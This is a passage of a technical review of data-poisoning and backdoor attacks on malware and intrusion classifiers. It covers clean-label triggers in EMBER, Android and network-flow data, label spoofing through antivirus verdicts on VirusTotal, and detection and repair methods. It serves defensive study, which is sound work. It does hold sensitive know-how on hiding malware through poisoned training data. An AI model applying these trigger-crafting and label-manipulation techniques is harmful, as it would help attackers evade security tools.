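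Yang and colleagues also built a detector that examines the finished model without access to its training data. The defender supplies 30 clean images of each known class, and the detector uses them to compute that class's typical internal features. It then searches, from 64 random starting points, for an artificial input that the model confidently assigns to a known class even though the input's internal features resemble those of no known class. If it finds one, the model has probably learned a hidden class.

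An AUC of 1 means a detector separates attacked and clean models perfectly, and an AUC of about 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detector scored 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on TinyImageNet, while two existing backdoor detectors scored between 0.36 and 0.60. Each score was calculated using only ten clean models, so the false alarm rate is uncertain. The search may be harder for malware because many file features are either present or absent, while pixels can change gradually.

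### Medians, trimming and bounded losses

Robust estimation replaces the mean with an estimate that a few extreme values cannot move far, such as the median or a trimmed mean. Statisticians compare these methods by their breakdown point, the smallest share of the data an attacker must control to move the estimate arbitrarily far.

The table applies these methods to the earlier example of 10,000 honest samples and 100 poisoned ones, assuming the honest samples are normally distributed. The shifts are in standard deviations.

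| Estimate | Shift with poison at 3 | With poison at 50 | With poison at 5,000 | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.03 | 0.5 | 50 | Close to 0 |
| Mean after trimming 5% from each end | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 5% |
| Median | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% |

Placing samples farther away no longer helps the attacker, but the estimate still moves a little, and small shifts can add up in a detector that keeps retraining. The breakdown point also applies only to the values used in a particular estimate, which is why a few fake clients could defeat the median in the F-Secure experiments.

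Robust methods lose some accuracy even when nobody is attacking. On normally distributed data, the random error of the median is about 25% larger than that of the mean. The loss can be much larger when legitimate data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. For example, trimming only the busiest of F-Secure's 247 clients, which was legitimate, would lower the average from 91,007 launches a day to about 68,600.

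The median can fail to reflect rare activity at all. Most machines in Microsoft's file study had no singletons, so the median count was zero. A detector that used the median as its baseline, with no allowance for spread, would treat every machine with a singleton as abnormal.

Bounded losses have a similar drawback in classifiers. A loss that flattens for large errors limits what the model learns from samples that strongly contradict it. Some of those samples may be poison, but the first correctly labelled samples of a new malware family can produce errors just as large, particularly if they resemble harmless software. A flat loss may also cause training to settle on a poor solution, because the samples with the largest errors no longer change the model.

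## Rare feature patterns as backdoor triggers

An attacker can build a backdoor trigger without extreme values by combining several ordinary values that almost never occur together. Hardly any clean sample then counteracts what the model learns from the poisoned ones, as was the case with the trigger phrases in the language-model experiments.

### Counting the evidence for one pattern

Suppose a training set has 500,000 harmless files and 500,000 malicious ones. Three features, A, B and C, each take a certain value in 1% of the files in each class, independently of one another. About one file in a million has all three values by chance, and in this example that file is malicious. An attacker then adds 100 harmless files that have all three values, so poisoned files make up about 0.01% of the training set.

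| Values present | Clean harmless files | Clean malicious files | Harmless share before poisoning | Harmless share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 50.5% |
| A and B | 50 | 50 | 50% | 75% |
| A, B and C | 0 | 1 | 0% | 99% |

The poison hardly changes the evidence about value A alone, but it supplies nearly all the evidence about the combination. A decision tree that splits on all three features will put the poisoned files in a leaf that holds one malicious file and 100 harmless ones. Malware with the trigger lands in the same leaf, so the tree classifies it as harmless.

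A linear model is harder to backdoor with a rare combination of common values. It has a weight for each value but none for the combination, and because each value appears in thousands of clean files, the poisoned files have little effect on its weight. Against such a model, the attacker does better with values that are individually rare.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. A test set of 200,000 clean files would contain the combination 0.2 times on average, so about 82% of such sets would not contain it. If a set did contain one such file, misclassifying it would lower accuracy by 0.0005 percentage points.

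The table omits a weakness of clean-label poisoning. The poisoned files are harmless, and their other features usually show it, so the model can often label them correctly without using the trigger. Malware that later carries the trigger also keeps its malicious features, which the learned association between the trigger and the harmless label has to outweigh. Researchers therefore need experiments to find out how many poisoned files an attacker would have to add.

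### Windows, PDF and Android files

In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) tested clean-label backdoors on three types of file. Most of their experiments used EMBER, a public data set of Windows program features, with 600,000 labelled training samples, half of them malicious. They put the trigger into harmless programs, trained a model on the poisoned data, then added the trigger to malware that a clean model had recognised.

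The researchers compared three kinds of trigger: the rarest values of influential features, common values with little effect on the classification, and values that often occur together in harmless programs. The table shows the attack success rates when the attacker could change any feature.

| Model | Features in trigger | Poison share | Rarest values | Common values with little effect | Values that occur together in harmless files |
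|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 8 | 0.25% | 68% | 69% | 50% |
| Boosted trees | 8 | 1% | 85% | 97% | 76% |
| Boosted trees | 16 | 0.25% | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| Neural network | 16 | 0.5% | 81% | 79% | 88% |
| Neural network | 16 | 2% | 49% | 46% | 89% |
| Neural network | 128 | 1% | 98% | 98% | 99% |

Clean-set performance barely changed. For the boosted trees, accuracy moved by less than 0.1 percentage points on average.

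*Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors (2026)* describes a trade-off in which rare values may give a stronger signal, while values typical of harmless files may be harder to detect but less effective. The table only partly supports this. The rarest values never clearly worked best, probably because a combination can be unique even when each value in it is common. When Severi and colleagues chose each value separately, three or four features were enough to produce a combination that no clean sample had.

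The values in the last column did occur together in clean data. Even with 32 features, hundreds or thousands of clean samples had the whole pattern, which made the poisoned files much harder to filter out. Most of those clean samples were presumably harmless, since the researchers had chosen values associated with harmless software. Those samples' labels would then have supported the backdoor. A trigger therefore has to be rare in malware, but not necessarily in the data as a whole.

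This kind of trigger also makes the results harder to interpret, because adding many typical features of harmless software to a malicious file might fool even a clean model. The researchers checked how clean models classified harmless files with the trigger, but gave no matching figure for malware. For the neural network, the success rate of the 16-feature trigger stayed between 88% and 89% as the poison share rose from 0.5% to 2%. One would expect such a flat response if the trigger could often fool the model without any poisoning.

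The results for boosted trees are better evidence of a learned backdoor. With a trigger of four rare values, attack success rose from 38% to 80% as the share of poisoned samples rose from 0.25% to 2%. The neural network's results for separately chosen values are puzzling because adding more poisoned samples made the 16-feature attacks weaker.

### Whether real files can carry the trigger

In those experiments, the attacker edited lists of numbers. A real attacker has to edit a program without breaking it, and many of EMBER's 2,351 features are hashed summaries that are very hard to set to a chosen value. Severi and colleagues found 17 features that their software could change independently of one another. With these features and a poison share of 1%, the attack's success rate against the boosted trees fell to between 17% and 55%, depending on the trigger and the experiment.

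The attack was even less effective when the attacker also lacked access to the model and had only a fifth of the training data. The poisoned model's accuracy on malware with the trigger fell by about 11% at a poisoning rate of 1% and by about 40% at 4%.

The researchers then tried to add a trigger designed for the boosted trees to 100 harmless programs and 100 malicious ones. They succeeded with 75 of the harmless programs, and a sandbox still classified all 75 as harmless. The trigger did not change any harmless program's label in scans with two antivirus products either. These results support the assumption that labels stay correct, at least for the kind of labels scanning services provide.

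Of the 100 malicious programs, 93 behaved maliciously in the sandbox before the trigger was added, but only 47 could be given the trigger and still do so. An attacker might be unable to use the backdoor for about half of their existing malware, but someone writing new malware could design it around the trigger.

The tests on other file types also limited the attacker to changes that could be made to real files. The PDF data set had 10,000 files, and the classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. With a 30-feature trigger and a poison share of 1.5%, the attack succeeded 79% of the time on average, although results varied widely at lower poison shares.

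The Android experiment used Drebin and its linear classifier. The attacker could only add entries to an app's list of permissions and hardware requirements. A 30-feature trigger succeeded 57% of the time at a poison share of 2%. The lower rate fits the earlier point about linear models, but the limited choice of features and the use of a substitute model to design the trigger probably also contributed.

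### Hiding one chosen program

In *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* (2020), Shapira, Berend and colleagues tried to hide individual malicious files instead of whole malware families. Their trigger was three extra sections, or blocks of content, that did not affect how a program ran. The average file in their data had about seven sections, so three more would not stand out. They added the sections to the harmless files most similar to the chosen malware, retrained the model, and tested it on the malware with the same sections added.

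They repeated this for 100 samples from each of 234 malware families in EMBER, 23,400 attacks in all. The table shows the average share of poisoned data needed to lower detection of the chosen samples to a given level.

| Detection rate of chosen samples | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| 20% | 6.3% | 5.2% |
| 0% | 8.7% | 7.5% |

The paper's abstract says detection fell from 99.23% to 0%. The 0% matches the experiments, but the 99.23% is doubtful because the body of the paper gives it as the share of family-wide attacks that one of the proposed defences caught. Overall accuracy was 97.87% for the clean boosted trees and 95.72% for the clean neural network, and it fell only to 97.12% and 94.91% at the highest poison shares.

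In a training set of 600,000 files, 8.7% is about 52,000, while Severi and colleagues used 6,000, or 1%. Real programs can easily carry the extra sections that form the trigger, but these sections change only a small part of what the model measures, which is probably why the attack needs more files. One or two sections had too little effect.

Shapira and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need a few million files to succeed every time against detectors trained on public sources. A large botnet might upload that many. The researchers also considered an attacker who hides the pattern in a widely used code library, so other people's programs carry it into the training data. This attacker could not choose the most similar harmless files. The attack still worked with randomly chosen files, but less well.

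To test the attack on real malware, the researchers added the sections to several copies of WannaCry, the ransomware that spread worldwide in 2017. With 8% of the training data poisoned, the models missed every modified copy, although clean models had detected the originals. The researchers did not report how clean models classified the modified copies. But detection fell gradually as the poison share rose, which suggests that the sections alone were not enough to hide malware.

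These attacks left other malware detectable because it did not contain the trigger. The results don't show whether another malicious program with the same three sections would also have passed.

### A trigger that works for one author's malware

Most attackers only want to hide their own malware. A backdoor that hides any malware would also help their competitors, and it may be easier for defenders to find. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a trigger designed to work only in combination with features that the attacker's own malware samples already share. Neither the trigger nor those features should be enough to hide malware on their own.

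The researchers searched for a trigger by balancing several goals: the attacker's malware should pass when it carries the trigger, other malware with the trigger should not, the classifier's verdicts on harmless apps should not change, and the trigger should be small. They alternated between updating the trigger and updating a local copy of the poisoned model until both stopped changing. To make the poisoned samples, they added the trigger to randomly chosen harmless apps and left the labels unchanged.

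The data consisted of 134,759 harmless and 14,775 malicious Android apps from 2015 and 2016. The researchers used two thirds of the apps for training, so poisoning 0.1% of the training set meant about 100 apps. The classifier was a neural network that used 10,000 features. The table shows five of the ten families tested. For three of them, the researchers also built triggers from pieces of real app code, which add extra features.

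| Malware family | Own malware that passed | Other malware that passed | Own, with real code | Other, with real code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 98% | 23% | 93% | 13% |
| Leadbolt | 93% | 9% | 79% | 4% |
| Tencentprotect | 95% | 50% | 92% | 42% |
| Cussul | 92% | 66% | – | – |
| Airpush | 74% | 12% | – | – |

The model's F1 on clean apps stayed between 0.923 and 0.928 across all ten families, compared with 0.926 before the attack.

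The trigger was least selective for Cussul, whose features were also common in other malware. Airpush was harder to hide because many of its samples had a large number of malicious features for the trigger to outweigh.

Malware from other families helps test whether the trigger could fool a model by itself. Only 9% of it got past the model with the Leadbolt trigger, so that trigger clearly did not disguise malware in general. The evidence is weaker for Cussul, whose trigger let two thirds of other malware through.

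The attack can work even when a vendor may already have examples of the attacker's malware. The researchers tested three malware families, adding about two thirds of each family's samples to the training data, correctly labelled as malicious. The attack still succeeded between 88% and nearly 100% of the time. Those samples did not contain the trigger, so they gave the model no evidence that files with that combination of features could be malicious.

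The attacker's knowledge of the data mattered more for some families than others. When the attacker had only a tenth of the training data to design the trigger, the attack's success rate stayed at 95% for Mobisec but fell to 49% for Tencentprotect.

The selective trigger also helped the backdoor evade inspection. MNTD, an existing detection method, trains thousands of small models, half of them with random backdoors, and then trains a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. It scored an AUC of 0.96 on models with a backdoor that hides any malware, but only 0.52 to 0.55 on models with the selective one, little better than guessing. The comparison was not quite even, because for the general backdoor the researchers trained MNTD on triggers made from the same kind of features as the real trigger.

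The triggers contained 17 to 47 features, so the largest could almost double the number of active features in an average app, which had about 50. The researchers considered this inconspicuous because some apps had around 200. They took code only from harmless apps to keep the poisoned apps from being labelled malicious, but the final label would still depend on how antivirus engines judged the altered apps. They split the data at random instead of by date, so the experiments did not measure how drift would affect the backdoor.

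### Adding connections to network traffic

Triggers are harder to build for network classifiers because one training sample may summarise many connections. In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023) attacked models that use logs from Zeek, a popular network monitor. Each sample covered one machine's connections over a 30-second window, with features such as the total number of bytes and the longest connection.

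The attacker controls one or a few machines on the monitored network and can make them open extra connections, but cannot remove existing traffic or change labels. Extra connections can raise a total or a maximum but never lower it. The researchers therefore chose high values of eight features associated with botnet traffic, and looked for a real sequence of connections that produced similar values. Adding that sequence to harmless traffic taught the model to associate those values with the harmless class.

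In the main experiment, the model had to recognise traffic from the Neris botnet in CTU-13, a public data set recorded on a university network. Against boosted trees, the attack succeeded up to 70% of the time when 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, and up to 95% when 1% was. The neural network was generally more resistant. Across this experiment's settings, F1 on clean data fell by less than 0.037 on average, a larger drop than in most of the file experiments.

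Unlike the combination in the count table, this trigger has values similar to those of real botnet samples, which should contradict the association. The attack may still have worked because malicious traffic was so scarce. If one sample in 500 is malicious and a tenth of the malicious samples resemble the trigger, those similar samples make up 0.02% of the training set. Poisoned samples making up 0.1% of the set would outnumber them five to one.

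The trigger is also unlikely to have fooled the model without poisoning, because a clean model should treat values typical of botnet traffic as further evidence of a botnet. The high success rates are therefore better evidence of a learned backdoor than the results for triggers made of typically harmless values.

The assumption that poisoned samples will be labeled "harmless" is less likely to hold here. In the basic version of the attack, the harmless machine repeats connections taken from real malicious traffic. If the vendor labels traffic by machine, these samples may well stay "harmless", but a vendor who checks the connections themselves might label them differently. The researchers also generated connections that looked more like ordinary traffic, and this version worked about as well or better. They warned, however, that some generated connections might break the rules of TCP, the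 protocol most internet connections use, in which case real machines could not produce them.

The attack's success also depended on how the model represented traffic. In another test, an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input, produced the features from blocks of 100 connections. Although the trigger took up 50 connections in each block, the attack succeeded only 7% of the time at a poison share of 1% and 63% at 10%. An attacker could predict how extra connections would change a total or a maximum, but probably had much less control over the learned features.

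### Time-based features at very low poison shares

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) used far less poison. They trained a neural network on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public data set in which each sample uses more than 80 features to describe a single flow, or exchange between two machines. They varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.0005% to 1% and measured how often the trigger made the model classify four kinds of attack as harmless.

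Features that measure time were the most susceptible. Triggers based on the total or longest gap between packets almost always succeeded, even at the lowest poison shares. Triggers based on the number of packets per second needed considerably larger shares. But a trigger that combined two of these packet rates approached 100% success even at the lowest shares, which fits the idea that a combination can be a stronger trigger than its parts.

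When the trigger combined flow duration with the total time between outgoing packets, a poisoning rate of 0.002% gave an 80% success rate for brute-force attacks, which try many passwords. At 0.005%, the success rate was 100% for botnet traffic and for distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target from many machines. Accuracy on clean data stayed at about 97%.

In a training set of ten million flows, 0.001% is 100 flows. Spelter and colleagues' main result is that this share can be enough for a backdoor to work, but it was not always enough. In one series of brute-force tests, the success rate was 28% at 0.001%, 79% at 0.002% and 100% at 0.005%.

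A real attacker might not do as well, because the researchers changed feature values directly and did not test the triggers with real traffic. The features also depend on one another. Packets per second, for example, is the number of packets divided by the duration, so a real flow cannot change only one of the three. Some of the poisoned samples may therefore describe flows that could not exist. Such patterns would never appear in clean data, which may partly explain why so few samples were enough.

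An attacker also has only partial control over timing. Malware can wait before sending its next packet, but the gaps between incoming packets depend on the other machine and the network. The paper doesn't state whether the altered flows kept their correct labels, so its poisoning rates are not directly comparable with those of the clean-label studies.

When Spelter and colleagues looked for features that could make a model misclassify attacks, they found that clean models already reacted strongly to some of them. In one poisoned model, 20 features that had not been poisoned needed a smaller change than the poisoned feature to make at least 80% of the attacks pass as harmless. The four most sensitive features all measured the time between packets. Some of the success of time-based triggers may therefore come from the model's existing weaknesses. This can't be ruled out from the results, which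 start at a poisoning rate of 0.0005% and include no unpoisoned model for comparison.

### Comparing a suspect model with a trusted one

Spelter and colleagues developed a detection method that accounts for this original sensitivity. It first tests one feature at a time on a sample of attack flows by shifting the feature's value, replacing it with a fixed value, or copying values from harmless flows. It then records the smallest change that makes enough of the attacks (for example, 80%) pass as harmless, and how many pass.

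The defender then trains a second model of the same design to imitate the suspect model's harmless behaviour, using a small set of data that the defender trusts. Running the same tests on both models shows which features have become unusually sensitive. Let *a* be the difference between the models in the smallest change needed, and *b* the difference in the share of attacks that pass. The method divides each by the largest value found for any feature, then calculates

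score = (*a* + *b* + √(*a*² + *b*²)) / 3

The features with the highest scores are the most likely to be part of a trigger. The researchers reported results for three poisoned features:

| Poisoned feature | Score | Rank | Highest score of an untouched feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow duration | 1.070 | 1 | 0.667 |
| Incoming packets per second | 0.986 | 1 | Lower, but not given |
| Total gap between incoming packets | 0.889 | 2 | 0.914 |

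In the last case, incoming packets per second ranked first. That feature is closely related to the poisoned one, so an engineer would still have looked in the right area.

For flow duration, attack success rates in the two models differed by only 16 percentage points. Poisoning mainly changed how far the feature had to move for an attack to succeed, which a test that measured only success rates could easily have missed.

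A high score does not prove that a model is poisoned. If the models differ at all in the changes they need, the division gives at least one feature *a* = 1, and therefore a score of at least 0.67. Two clean models trained on different data would also produce a top-ranked feature. The method can help locate a trigger, but the published results don't show how often it would flag a clean model.

Once the defender has found the trigger, the researchers suggest removing matching training samples and retraining. If the original data are unavailable, the defender can instead disable the neurons that react most strongly to the trigger and then retrain the model briefly on clean data. This usually worked well in the brute-force tests:

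| Poison share | Attack success before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 100% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.05% | 100% | 1% |

The researchers did not explain why so much of the backdoor survived at 0.005%, the lowest share that had given complete success.

The detection method may have more trouble with triggers that combine features, because it changes only one feature at a time. In the count table at the start of this section, value A alone barely predicts whether a file is harmless, even after poisoning. Spelter and colleagues acknowledge that spreading a trigger over several features may weaken the signal from each one, and their published feature rankings cover only single-feature triggers.

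## Manipulating the source of the labels

Most of the backdoor attacks on malware classifiers relied on the poisoned files keeping labels that suited the attacker. Those labels usually come from antivirus engines. An attacker who can predict how the engines will react to a file can in effect choose its label without access to the vendor's systems.

### Why antivirus engines supply the labels

People who build training sets use antivirus verdicts as labels because an engine can scan a file in seconds and rarely flags a harmless one. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces this practice through the public data sets that malware researchers use most. EMBER takes its labels from VirusTotal, BODMAS takes most of its family labels from the verdicts of several vendors, and SOREL-20M combines several security sources.

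With VirusTotal, a common rule is to label a file malicious if about ten or more of the roughly 70 engines flag it, and harmless if few or none do. Subscribers can download files that others have uploaded, along with the scan results, so an attacker's file can end up in a stranger's training set already labeled.

### Unusual to the labeller, ordinary to the classifier

Antivirus engines still depend heavily on signatures, which are hashes, strings or byte patterns taken from known malware. A single match can lead an engine to flag a file, even if the rest of the file is ordinary. A classifier's features usually summarise much more of the file. EMBER's features, for example, include how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs. Changing ten bytes in a 500,000-byte file shifts each frequency by at most 0.002 percentage points.

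The attack exploits this difference. Let φ(*x*) be the features the classifier computes from a file *x*, and L(*x*) the label the engines give it. The attacker needs an altered version *x*′ for which φ(*x*′) ≈ φ(*x*) but L(*x*′) ≠ L(*x*). Training on *x*′ is then almost the same as training on *x* with the wrong label. If enough such files enter the training set, they outweigh the few correctly labelled samples near *x*, and the model misclassifies the original file too.

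Manipulating the source of the labels can hide malware or make the detector flag legitimate software. The poisoned files have ordinary features either way, so a filter that looks for extreme values catches few of them.

### Eight detectors and 13 engines

Yang and colleagues tested the attack on 241,070 Windows programs, half of them malicious. They trained eight detectors that represent files in six ways, including raw bytes, instruction sequences, and images made from the file's contents. The labels came from 13 antivirus engines that the researchers ran themselves.

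The researchers chose as targets 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs that the clean detectors classified correctly. For each target, they made a slightly altered file that received the opposite label, then made many small variations of it. They added between 5 and 100 of these files per target to the training data, retrained the detectors, and tested them on the original targets.

The table shows the average attack success rate across the eight detectors in two versions of the experiment. In one, Microsoft Defender alone supplied the labels. In the other, a file counted as harmless only if all 13 engines found nothing.

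| Poisoned files per target | Poison share, all 60 targets | Success, Defender labels | Success, 13 engines | Malware hidden, 13 engines | Harmless files flagged, 13 engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.220% | 64.58% | 56.25% | 54.17% | 58.33% |
| 10 | 0.404% | 79.79% | 70.42% | 69.58% | 71.25% |
| 25 | 0.955% | 90.63% | 82.08% | 83.73% | 80.42% |
| 50 | 1.874% | 94.79% | 83.33% | 85.41% | 81.25% |
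| 100 | 3.711% | 97.92% | 92.08% | 96.66% | 87.50% |

The paper's abstract pairs the 92.08% success rate with a poisoning budget of 0.06%, but that budget is for each target. The training set contained the poisoned files for all 60 targets at once, about 6,000 files or 3.711% of the set. The 92.08% rate therefore doesn't show what an attacker could achieve by controlling only 0.06% of the data.

Separate tests with one target at a time give better evidence for the smaller share. The targets were the WannaCry ransomware and avp.exe, the main scanning program of Kaspersky's antivirus product. With labels from 13 engines and only five poisoned files, four of the eight detectors missed WannaCry and six flagged avp.exe as malware. With 100 poisoned files, all eight misclassified both. The poison share in these tests actually was about 0.06%, although two programs are a small sample.

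Poisoning hardly changed performance on the clean set. The clean detectors had an average F1 of 97.43%, and the lowest average in any poisoned setting was 97.28%. None of the six existing defences tested brought the attack's average success rate below 82%.

Success rates for individual detectors often differed widely from the averages. With five poisoned files per target and labels from 13 engines, the attack succeeded 85% of the time against one image-based detector and 23% against another. Adding more poisoned files did not always raise the success rate. Against MalConv2, which reads raw bytes, it fell from 97% with 25 files per target to 70% with 50, then rose to 87% with 100. Random variation in training probably explains part of this.

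Using 13 engines instead of one made the attack only slightly less effective. A file was labelled malicious if even one engine flagged it, so it was easy to get harmless software mislabelled. Hiding malware was much harder because the altered file had to evade all 13 engines.

### What happened on VirusTotal

The researchers also submitted the original and altered versions of 30 harmless and 30 malicious programs to VirusTotal. Altering the harmless programs raised their average number of detections from 0 to 25.90. This is well above the usual threshold of about ten, so someone building a data set from those results would label the altered versions malicious.

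The altered malware still averaged 29.43 detections, down from 52.40. Under the usual rules it would keep its malicious label, so the experiment did not show that an attacker can hide malware from a training set labelled by VirusTotal. The average sample evaded about 23 engines but would have needed to evade about 43 to fall below ten detections.

Yang and colleagues roughly estimate that an attacker might need to change only about 0.063% of a file to get past all 70 or so engines. They got this figure by multiplying the average change needed for one engine by 70. It assumes that the attacker could work out what each of the remaining engines reacts to, which the experiment didn't test.

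If detections by ten of 70 engines are enough for a malicious label, an attacker needs only ten engines to flag a harmless program, but must get several dozen to miss a widely detected malicious one. Raising the threshold would make it harder to get harmless programs labeled malicious but easier to hide malware. A dataset builder can leave out files with an intermediate number of detections, but this would also remove many legitimately ambiguous files.

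### Label spoofing on Android

Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Under Siege*, had earlier used the same weakness to get harmless Android apps labelled as malicious. They gave each app a tiny file that antivirus engines recognise as malicious. The file did nothing when the app ran, and they put it in a part of the app that common research detectors don't examine, so the label changed but the classifier's features stayed the same.

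The researchers uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal. At least one engine flagged each app, and on average 13 of 62 did. As a control, they submitted 20,284 apps that they had unpacked and repacked without adding anything. No engine flagged any of these, so the added file must have caused the detections. An app with 13 detections would be labeled malicious under a threshold of ten, but a threshold of 20 would have excluded nearly all of the altered apps from the malicious class.

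To avoid polluting public data, Lan and colleagues asked VirusTotal to delete the 160 apps and only simulated the poisoning. They used about 40,000 apps, half of them malicious, and relabeled some harmless training samples as malicious. The next table shows how much malware each detector caught when set to flag 0.1% of harmless apps. MaMaDroid and MalScan are two other ways of turning an app into features, based on how its code calls functions.

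| Features and model | No poison | 1% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear | 60.1% | 56.9% | 39.7% |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 85.2% | 83.9% | 76.8% |
| Drebin, neural network | 54.9% | 43.3% | 6.2% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 60.0% | 56.4% | 50.1% |
| MalScan, random forest | 67.8% | 66.0% | 62.8% |

At a poisoning rate of 1%, only the neural network's performance dropped much, and its results varied widely between training runs. These attacks relabelled harmless apps at random, so most of the wrong labels fell among similar apps with correct labels, which were numerous enough to outweigh them.

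Aiming at a single app took far less poison. The researchers tried to make the detectors flag TikTok by adding slightly different copies of its features, labelled malicious. Their headline result is that five copies, or 0.015% of the training set, were enough. That depends on how many false alarms the detector allows:

| Features and model | 5 copies, 1% false positives | 5 copies, 0.1% false positives | 100 copies, 0.1% false positives |
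|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Drebin, neural network | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| MalScan, random forest | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Each percentage is the share of ten training runs in which the detector flagged TikTok. A detector set to allow fewer false positives flags an app only at a higher score. The poison presumably raised TikTok's score in the linear model enough to cross the lower threshold but not the higher one, even with 1,000 copies. Since TikTok was the only target, the results don't show whether the attack would work on other apps.

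This attack requires the attacker to know which part of the app the detector ignores. A vendor could defeat this version by including that part in the features, as Lan and colleagues recommend. The Windows attack does not require such knowledge, because its changes are too small to make much difference to most feature sets.

### How many of the labels have to be wrong

In practice, labelling errors rarely affect every altered file. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, tested the effect of mislabelling only some of them. They used automated tools to alter real malware so that a detector would miss it, and added some of these files to the training data of boosted trees that used EMBER's features. They varied the share of added files from 0.1% to 20% and the fraction of those files labelled harmless from none to all, training 99 models on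 each of two collections. They measured how often other altered malware evaded each model.

In the first collection, which the researchers had sorted by malware family, the model missed 26.1% of altered malware when trained without altered files. When altered files made up 0.5% of the training data and all were mislabeled, the model missed 92.8%. Its F1 on ordinary test files was 0.9960 in both cases.

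By contrast, when all or 90% of the added files were labeled correctly, the models generally caught more altered malware than before. In the first collection, the models began to get worse when 20% of the labels were wrong. In the second, which the researchers had sorted by type of malware, the models still improved at 20% and sometimes at 30%. That collection was more varied, and its original model already missed 72.9% of altered malware, so partly correct labels could help more.

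It is surprising that mislabeling 20% of the files could do harm, because the correct labels would still be the majority in a leaf. The detection threshold may explain it. Elsewhere in the study, Košťál and Jureček count a file as malware only if its score is at least 0.871. If they applied the same threshold to the retrained models, a group of similar malware files with 20% of its labels wrong would score about 0.8 and be missed, while a group with 10% wrong would score about 0.9 and be detected. The paper does not give the threshold for those models, so this is only a guess. If this is right, a strict threshold protects harmless software from defamation but lets an attacker hide malware with fewer wrong labels.

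The size of the effect may not carry over to other data. The model trained on the first collection detected only 27.5% of the malware in the second, which suggests it had learned a narrow set of families. The researchers also assigned the wrong labels themselves, so the experiment measured how mislabelled files affect a model, but not how often antivirus engines would mislabel them.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

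There are few first-hand accounts of attacks on labels. They differ in whether they show that someone meant to corrupt the labels and whether any model got worse as a result.

There is good evidence that spammers have deliberately mislabeled email in Gmail, where users' "not spam" reports can serve as labels. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as legitimate. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), he counts at least four large campaigns between late November 2017 and early 2018. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for reports on that scale. But he doesn't say how many reports the spammers filed or how much more spam got through, so the harm is unknown.

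The VirusTotal case is weaker on both points. McAfee's threat research team contributed it to ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The team had found many samples of one ransomware family that shared 74% to 98% of their code. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, all the samples had the same compile time, and the researchers discovered that someone had used a code-rewriting tool to produce them from an original file. Several vendors classified the samples as part of the ransomware family, even though most of the samples would not run.

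The final step listed in an early version of the ATLAS entry, *added VirusTotal case-study*, is that the samples poisoned the data set used to train models to recognise the family. The published accounts include no measurements of any model before and after it trained on the samples. They also don't identify the uploader or give a motive. The uploader may have wanted to corrupt training data, test the tool, or check which engines would detect its output. The case does show that engines labelled files as malicious even though most of them could not do any harm, and that anyone collecting samples from VirusTotal could have picked them up.

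The best evidence of harm is still Microsoft's account of its false alarms in March 2013. An attack caused them by corrupting the verdicts of an automated labelling system. The account does not show that a classifier later learned from those verdicts.

Kaspersky also attacked its own spam filter in an internal test, described in Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*. The test shows that the company took the risk seriously, but it doesn't show that outsiders had exploited it.

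### Records, duplicates and second scans

Yang and colleagues proposed several checks on how files enter a training set, but did not test any of them. The first is to record where each sample came from and how it got its label. A vendor could then give less weight to public uploads than to files from its own customers or from trusted collections.

Digital signatures are one way to check where a program came from. The Android attack required repacking each app, which invalidates the developer's original signature. A vendor with a list of legitimate developers' signatures could detect that a supposed copy of TikTok did not come from TikTok's developer. Lan and colleagues suggest such lists but didn't test them, and expect them to cover only some legitimate apps. The lists also wouldn't help with the many harmless programs that have no signature.

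Knowing each sample's source also lets developers limit how many samples each source contributes. Bursztein recommends capping the number of examples from each user, or giving less weight to each further example, but reports no measurements of how well this works. The closest test is F-Secure's experiment with process launches, where giving every client equal weight barely slowed an attacker trying to make one rare event look normal. Bursztein also notes that limits on accounts and addresses create a market for fake and stolen ones.

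A limit on near-duplicates could work even if the attacker uses many accounts, because the Windows and TikTok attacks both relied on slight variations of the same file. The vendor would group very similar files and cap either their number or their total weight in training. The cap would have to be low, because five files per target were enough for a 56% success rate with labels from 13 engines. The grouping would also have to allow some variation, because a 90% similarity threshold would have missed some of the samples in the VirusTotal case, where similarity was as low as 74%. But a looser threshold would also group genuine variants of a malware family, which a classifier needs in order to learn how the family varies.

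Engineers have good reason to inspect near-duplicates with conflicting labels in a training set, such as the real avp.exe labelled harmless and 100 close copies labelled malicious. Lan and colleagues suggest searching for such conflicts in future work. But the targets in the Windows experiment came from the test set, so the training data may not have contained a correctly labelled original to compare with the poisoned copies.

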